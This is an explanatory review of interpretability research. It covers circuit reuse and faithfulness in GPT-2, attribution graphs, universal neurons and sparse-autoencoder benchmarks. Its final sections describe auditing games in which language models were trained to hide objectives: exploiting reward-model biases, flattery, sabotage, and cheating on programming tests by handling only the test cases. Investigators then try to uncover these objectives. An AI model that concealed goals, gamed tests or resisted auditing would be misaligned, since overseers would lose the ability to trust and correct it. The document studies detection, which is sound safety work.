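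The circuits for the name and colour tasks used 32 heads in total, and 25 of these (78%) appeared in both. In each task, some heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and others copy a word from earlier in the text. The circuits differ mainly in the middle. For names, inhibition heads direct the copying heads away from the repeated name, while for colours, three "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about. When the researchers stopped those three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as choosing randomly among three colours.

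The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their effect over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. When the researchers made these heads and one negative mover head act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The copying heads responded to the change as expected from the name circuit. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the count of shared heads, which depends on the researchers' cut-off for calling a head important.

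Both tasks end by copying one of a few words from the prompt, so they may share more than most pairs of tasks do. A GPT-2 Small circuit for choosing a year later than one in the prompt has essentially no heads in common with the name circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that heads selected on symbolic problems also mattered for problems in ordinary English. It similarly cautions that the heads may have helped only to produce the answer, because both kinds of problem had yes-or-no answers.

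### The same task with altered prompts

A small change to the prompt can show whether researchers have understood a circuit. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a few words, such as "Mary was happy", to the Mary and John sentences just before John gives the drink, so that both names appear twice. If the circuit worked by removing repeated names and outputting the one left over, it would have no name left to output. They also tried sentences that mention Mary three times.

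| "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The numbers are again the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The full model did worse on the new sentences, but the original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. The test caused this by erasing the signal that "Mary" was repeated. The original circuit had connections to the duplicate token heads only from the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original sentences, and the researchers replaced everything else with averages.

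They then searched for a new circuit for each kind of sentence. Both new circuits contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 or 20 more from the extra mentions of "Mary". So the model used the same parts, but the three-step description of what they did (find the names, drop the repeated one, give the other) was too simple. For instance, one early head attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer.

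### What the faithfulness score depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the original name circuit on the original kind of sentence and varied only the test method. They disabled either whole heads or single connections between them. They replaced activations with either averages or values from one other sentence, either at every token or only at the tokens specified in the circuit. Depending on these choices, the same circuit scored anywhere from below 0% to above 100%.

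The percentage of the score difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the score difference is 4 for the full model and 2 for the circuit on one sentence, and 1 and 2 on another. The circuit recovers 50% of the difference on the first and 200% on the second, an average of 125%. If we average the differences before dividing, we get 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Wang and colleagues averaged first to get their figure of 87%. The circuit's score varied widely between individual sentences, so the average can be good even if the circuit and the model behave differently on many of them.

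Some of the choices have no right answer, because each option tests a slightly different task. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes everything it contributes, including information that is the same for every prompt, such as a token's position. Replacing it with the output from a similar prompt leaves that information in place. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program instead of learned in training. One connection carried only positions, so it belonged to the correct circuit under the first test but not under the second. In the name-prediction task, zeroing would include in the circuit the parts that determine that the next word should be a name, while replacing outputs with their average over similar sentences would leave those parts out. Two studies could therefore report different circuits for the same behaviour without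 either being wrong.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Fixing the test does not guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as these two:

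| Inputs A, B | A or B | A and B | First but not second | A without B | B without A | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The columns in bold are identical but the intermediate steps differ, so anyone explaining how a network computes XOR has to choose between those steps.

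The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits within it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could assign logical steps to a circuit's neurons in 536 ways, all consistent with the neurons' activations. They also started from two candidate methods and looked for neurons that carried out the steps. Both methods passed a strict causal test, in which changing a step always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. They passed it in 159 places in total.

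The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. A language model is far larger than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so we can't tell from these trends how many interpretations it would have. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in language models should show why.

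Some evidence now comes from real, though small, language models. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for the same task of continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were, and ran each search three times. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each circuit also worked on the other tokens, so the different connections are weak evidence of separate mechanisms. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

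To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Separate tests had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuits the method found for them differed in both structure and function.

These results are less worrying than those for XOR because the Pythia circuits seem to be different parts of one mechanism with redundant connections, while the XOR explanations conflict over the network's intermediate computations. But Makou and colleagues compared connections between whole components and did not look for different logical steps inside them.

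Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But someone who wants to know whether a model reached a decision for an acceptable reason probably does need one, because two explanations that fit equally well could give different reasons. Choosing the smallest circuit would not show which explanation is right, because the network may not use that circuit.

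### Attribution graphs

The circuits described so far are made of attention heads or connections, and researchers still have to work out what each part represents. Attribution graphs are made of latents, which already have descriptions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to imitate the model's MLPs. For a given prompt, they kept the attention patterns fixed and added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the real one. The effect of one latent on a later one is then a simple product. For two latents at the same token, leaving out some rescaling, it is

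contribution = strength of the first × (its decoder direction · the second's encoder direction)

The researchers calculated these contributions for all the active latents, discarded the small ones and manually grouped latents with similar meanings. This produced a diagram of how the prompt led to the answer. The diagram describes the transcoder, not the model, so they tested it by changing the latents' activations in the real model.

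Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California ones taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

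Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they write that the published examples are successes.

In one example, the same latent was active in two very different texts. When the model added 36 and 59, it used a latent for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. This latent was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this latent with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

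Several groups have since rebuilt the method for smaller open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that these replications reproduced many of the original findings. But they found that large error terms often prevented researchers from tracing the important steps. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general.

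The addition example may misdescribe how the model adds. Other researchers found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, but the graphs show separate latents for particular pairs of digits. The joint review attributes this to the transcoder, which learns to preserve information but not its geometry, so it can split a curve into separate latents, as an SAE can. The change from 1995 to 1998 shows that the latent affects the answer, but that could be true under either account.

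More recent work has made the graphs easier to produce. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. *ADAG* (2026) uses language models to describe groups of components in graphs of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. Lindsey and colleagues described such groups by hand.

### Features shared between languages

Attribution graphs also provide some of the best evidence that a model reuses features across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, latents for "small" and for opposites led to latents for "large", while separate latents tracked the language. Of the 27 latents the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after the researchers discarded small contributions.

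The swaps are more convincing than these counts. The researchers replaced the latents for opposites with latents for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Swapping "small" for "hot", or one language for another, also had the expected effect. However, the synonym swap needed activations about six times their normal strength. The graphs also miss an intermediate step, because the latents for opposites seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, which the method holds fixed.

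To see how general this was, the researchers counted how many latents were active on both a paragraph and its translation. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. English still had a special role, in that the latents for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether this sharing depends on English. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They also trained a 12-layer model without English, on the other four languages. For each latent, they measured how evenly its activity was spread across the languages, on a scale from 0 (active for only one language) to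 1 (equally active for all). The average was highest in the middle layers of every 12-layer model, including the one trained without English. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern, but a four-layer model did not.

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that languages share a model's middle layers because of the architecture, not because English dominates the training data. Their experiment supports ruling out English dominance better than it supports crediting the architecture, since they varied the mixture of languages much more than the architecture. Not every latent is shared across languages; the living-room latent, for example, failed on French.

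### Do different models learn the same neurons?

The examples so far show sharing within one model, except for the name circuit, which appears in both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that should be as alike as possible, since they had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds.

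They matched each neuron in one copy with the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. Some correlation would occur even if neurons were arbitrary mixtures of features, so they also rotated each layer's activations at random and found the best match among the resulting mixtures. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with the matched neurons was more than 0.5 higher than its average correlation with the matched mixtures.

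Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium passed, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off has no principled basis. It is also strict, since a neuron with a correlation of 0.8 would fail if the mixtures reached 0.35.

The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. One was active just after a comma and another in medical texts, while a third lowered the probability of numbers that could be years. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found that such neurons in GPT-2 Small mostly persisted from one late checkpoint to the next, and that removing them significantly affected the model's predictions.

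These small percentages don't contradict Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one main function, because a neuron can have a clear meaning in one model without having a counterpart in another.

### Why whole spaces can match when single features do not

Two models can even represent exactly the same information without having a single neuron in common. Suppose both represent two independent properties, x and y, which vary equally. The first model has a neuron for each. The second has neurons b₁ and b₂ that mix them:

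b₁ = (x + y)/√2

b₂ = (x − y)/√2

Each neuron in the second model has a correlation of only about 0.71, in absolute value, with each neuron in the first. If the second model mixed 100 properties evenly across 100 neurons, every correlation would be only 0.1. We can still recover the original properties exactly by combining neurons, for example x = (b₁ + b₂)/√2. Pairing up individual neurons would therefore miss a perfect match that a comparison allowing such combinations would find.

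Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier studies, mostly of image models, that found something similar. In one, networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions within them. In another, researchers joined the first part of one network to the last part of another with a linear layer, and the combined network worked almost as well.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired SAE latents from different language models when their activations were correlated, then measured whether the two sets were arranged in similar ways. It found significant similarities. For example, if latents for months are close together in one model and far from latents for emotions, the same may be true in the other.

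The arrangement of latents in two models can match even if many of the paired latents correspond only approximately. For example, a latent for "Monday" in one model might be paired with a latent for weekdays in general in the other, and both would still be near the latents for months. The similarity is therefore evidence that models organise concepts in similar ways, but not that they divide them into the same features.

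The whole-space match may be enough for practical purposes. A researcher who has found a direction for x in the first model could use shared text to fit a linear conversion between the two models, then look for x in the second model along b₁ + b₂, a direction that neither b₁ nor b₂ alone would have revealed.

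## Do the methods succeed when the right answer is known?

A wrong feature can do well on all the tests described so far. The spurious "French question" direction could appear in every run, respond to new French questions and change the output when researchers remove it. For a more direct test, researchers decide what a system will contain, build or train it accordingly, and count what a method finds and misses.

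The test systems range from random numbers arranged to look like activations to commercial language models trained to keep a secret. Researchers know every feature exactly in the artificial systems, but in the realistic ones they know only what they trained the model to do, not how it stores what it learned.

### Planted directions

Korznikov and colleagues, whose restricted SAEs did nearly as well as full ones on a real model, also tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time. These settings matched the artificial data, an advantage nobody has with a real model.

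In one version, all the directions were equally common. In the other, their frequencies varied as widely as they seem to in language models, from about 6% of activations down to about three in a million.

| | Equal frequencies | Realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Explained variance of those three | About 0.67 | About 0.71 |

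When the directions occurred equally often, only 3 of the 3,200 had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8, and the explained variance did not reveal this failure. TopK found nearly all the directions, though it differs from BatchTopK only in limiting the active latents for each input rather than across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves fewer alternative ways to reconstruct the activations.

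With realistic frequencies, the SAEs found mostly the common directions. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activity, while the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE therefore loses very little by ignoring the rarest half, even if that half includes the feature an auditor most wants to find.

### Is the test too hard?

With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, features interfere with each other. Two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 create interference of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 on the reading of any other feature. An active feature should read about 1, but with this much interference, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive ones will also read at least 1. Even an SAE whose encoder and decoder used exactly the right directions would therefore often activate the wrong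 latents. Still, TopK found nearly all the directions when they were equally common, so the interference doesn't make recovering the directions impossible.

*SynthSAEBench* is less crowded, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. This reduces the interference to about 0.21 of a typical feature's strength. The benchmark is also more like language in some ways, because its features are correlated and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

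The benchmark scores each latent as a detector of the planted feature it most resembles. Precision is the share of the latent's activations in which the feature is really present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches. The two are combined as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a latent with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.98 has an F1 of 0.88, which was also the highest average F1 of any SAE type. Linear probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974. A weighted sum can therefore detect these features almost perfectly, so crowding does not explain the SAEs' lower score.

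The average covers only features that some latent resembles. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, so at least three-quarters of the planted features had no latent of their own. The SAEs in the benchmark are deliberately too small, because SAEs for language models probably are too. Their size makes a latent more likely to mix several features, which, according to the paper, is part of the problem that SAE designers need to solve.

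The two tests rank the designs differently. Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs that recovered 7–9% of Korznikov and colleagues' directions, but they had the best latents on *SynthSAEBench*. Matching pursuit, which chooses one latent, subtracts its contribution and then chooses the next to fit what remains, had the best reconstructions on *SynthSAEBench*, but its latents matched the planted features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its latents got worse, so it was apparently using the interference between features to rebuild the activations.

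Korznikov and colleagues expect features to be even harder to recover from more realistic data, because the features in their own data were independent of each other. The *SynthSAEBench* results suggest that crowding may matter more than correlation, though the two studies score recovery differently. Nobody knows how crowded the features in a language model are. *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges that researchers can only guess at the right number of features and strength of correlation, and that real networks may contain structures nobody has thought to include in synthetic data.

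Both tests also assume that every feature is a single direction, which should favour SAEs. SAEs do worse when features share a plane, as in the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues.

### Planted circuits

Researchers can also plant a whole calculation, using a tool called Tracr that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. They then know what every part does. But most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and it has no superposition, so a method could do well on it and still fail on a network that learned from data.

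In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic by training networks to follow a known circuit. They replaced the activation of one part of the network with its activation on another input, and trained the network to give the same answer as the original program did after the same swap.

Swapping only the parts in the circuit can miss other parts that affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds the outputs of three parts: 3x + 2, x and −x. The last two cancel out, so the network always gives the right answer, and swapping the first part has the right effect. But if x is 1 and we swap in the second part's value for x = 5, the output changes from 5 to 9, even though that part has no role in the program. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the parts outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output.

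They built 86 networks this way, including one for a simplified version of the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. They compared five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks, scoring each method by how well it ranked the circuit's real connections above the others. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did best. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of these interventions, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages gradients over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

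An earlier comparison found no clear difference between ACDC and another method, subnetwork probing, but it relied partly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, which may be incomplete. On the new networks, ACDC scored higher in about 74% of pairings between the two methods' results. However, this ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks, which left very small gradients and so put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage.

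The researchers note that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, because setting parts outside a circuit to zero sometimes changed the network's output. However, many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. The study left out SAEs because each network performs a single small task and has too few features for superposition.

### An algorithm nobody planted

The small network learned modular addition through ordinary training. Researchers knew what it was supposed to compute but not how, until Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out its method in 2023.

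The method places each number around a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a clock with p hours, the number n goes at the angle 2πkn/p, where k is a whole number that sets how far each step moves around the circle. The identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and a similar one for the sine turn the positions of two numbers, a and b, into the position of their sum. Each possible answer c then gets the score

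cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is 1 when c is right. With a single value of k, wrong answers can come close, so the network adds up the scores for several values. A 12-hour clock shows how this helps with 9 + 5, which is 2 o'clock:

| Possible answer | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

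The explanation is exact and there are only p² possible sums, so researchers can compare the formula with the network on every one. They couldn't do that for a language model, whose possible inputs are practically endless. The features here are also circles, which an SAE would tend to split into separate latents.

### A hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to have a secret, and investigators try to discover it. Anthropic held the best-known game in 2025. The secret was that the model tried to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the secret.

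Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic planted this objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

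Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company later replaced the human teams with AI agents. These agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search tool for incriminating documents. If so, its success doesn't show that an SAE can reveal an objective when nobody has the training data it came from.

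In 2026, they tested whether agents could do without the documents. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, only on general text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. To win, it had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviours, not just list them.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that referred to "known reward model biases".

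This is a clear improvement, but the rate is still low. If the runs were independent, ten of them would produce at least one correct report 72–80% of the time, compared with at most 26% without the autoencoder. But an auditor who doesn't know the answer would have to decide which of the ten reports to believe.

The comparison with the SAE is also uneven. The autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents, whereas an SAE starts from random weights. Starting from a copy is fair, since a company auditing its own model could do the same, but "general text only" describes the autoencoder's extra training and not everything it had learned. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued.

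When agents had access to the training documents, an ordinary text search could work better than studying activations. Agents that could search only the early training text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. The autoencoder gave them no further benefit. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they expected the cause to be there and mostly searched that data instead.

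### Fourteen behaviours instead of one

One planted objective is a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always talk to the model, and it ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous rule.

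| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for it to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for its replies | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write the prompts, and none used activations. SAEs gave little benefit on average. Honesty steering made results worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

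SAEs helped in some cases. One model opposed AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, where it used latents for AI governance and criticism of government to decide what to ask. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with varied openings for the model's replies.

### Finding the objective without the feature

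An auditing game scores the final report, so its score doesn't directly measure whether a method identified the right features. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models secretly cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE showed the agent latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were closely related to the cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover it.

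An agent can also find a planted behaviour without identifying any feature behind it. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with the models. A high success rate in an auditing game therefore doesn't prove that researchers can identify features, and a low one may be due to the agent's limitations.

In the reward-model game, the SAE found latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for their common cause. The autoencoder that writes descriptions did mention the cause when it read activations from just before the middle of the model. One trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through described individual biases but not the cause. An auditor who had picked the later layer might have concluded that the model didn't represent the cause.

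Even the successful descriptions don't show which part of an activation carries the objective. Anthropic knows what it trained the model to do, so it can confirm that "reward model bias" is the right answer in the game. But it has no list of the directions or neurons that the training changed, so it can't confirm that any particular direction is the right feature.

### Are planted secrets like learned ones?

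Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow subject changes a small, readable part of its activations. A motive that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be spread more widely.

The agent's success rate varied greatly with how the models were trained. Across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that read or changed activations helped on average in the easier group. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with no extra tool. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model that hides a behaviour researchers did not plant.

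In most of these studies, every model also has something to find, so they don't measure how often the methods find something that isn't there. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing.

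Studying faults that nobody planted avoids the question of whether planted faults are realistic. For example, natural language autoencoders helped researchers explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 tended to answer English prompts in Russian. Such cases are better evidence about ordinary training than any planted secret, but they include only faults that someone noticed and managed to explain, so they can't be used to estimate how many others the method missed.
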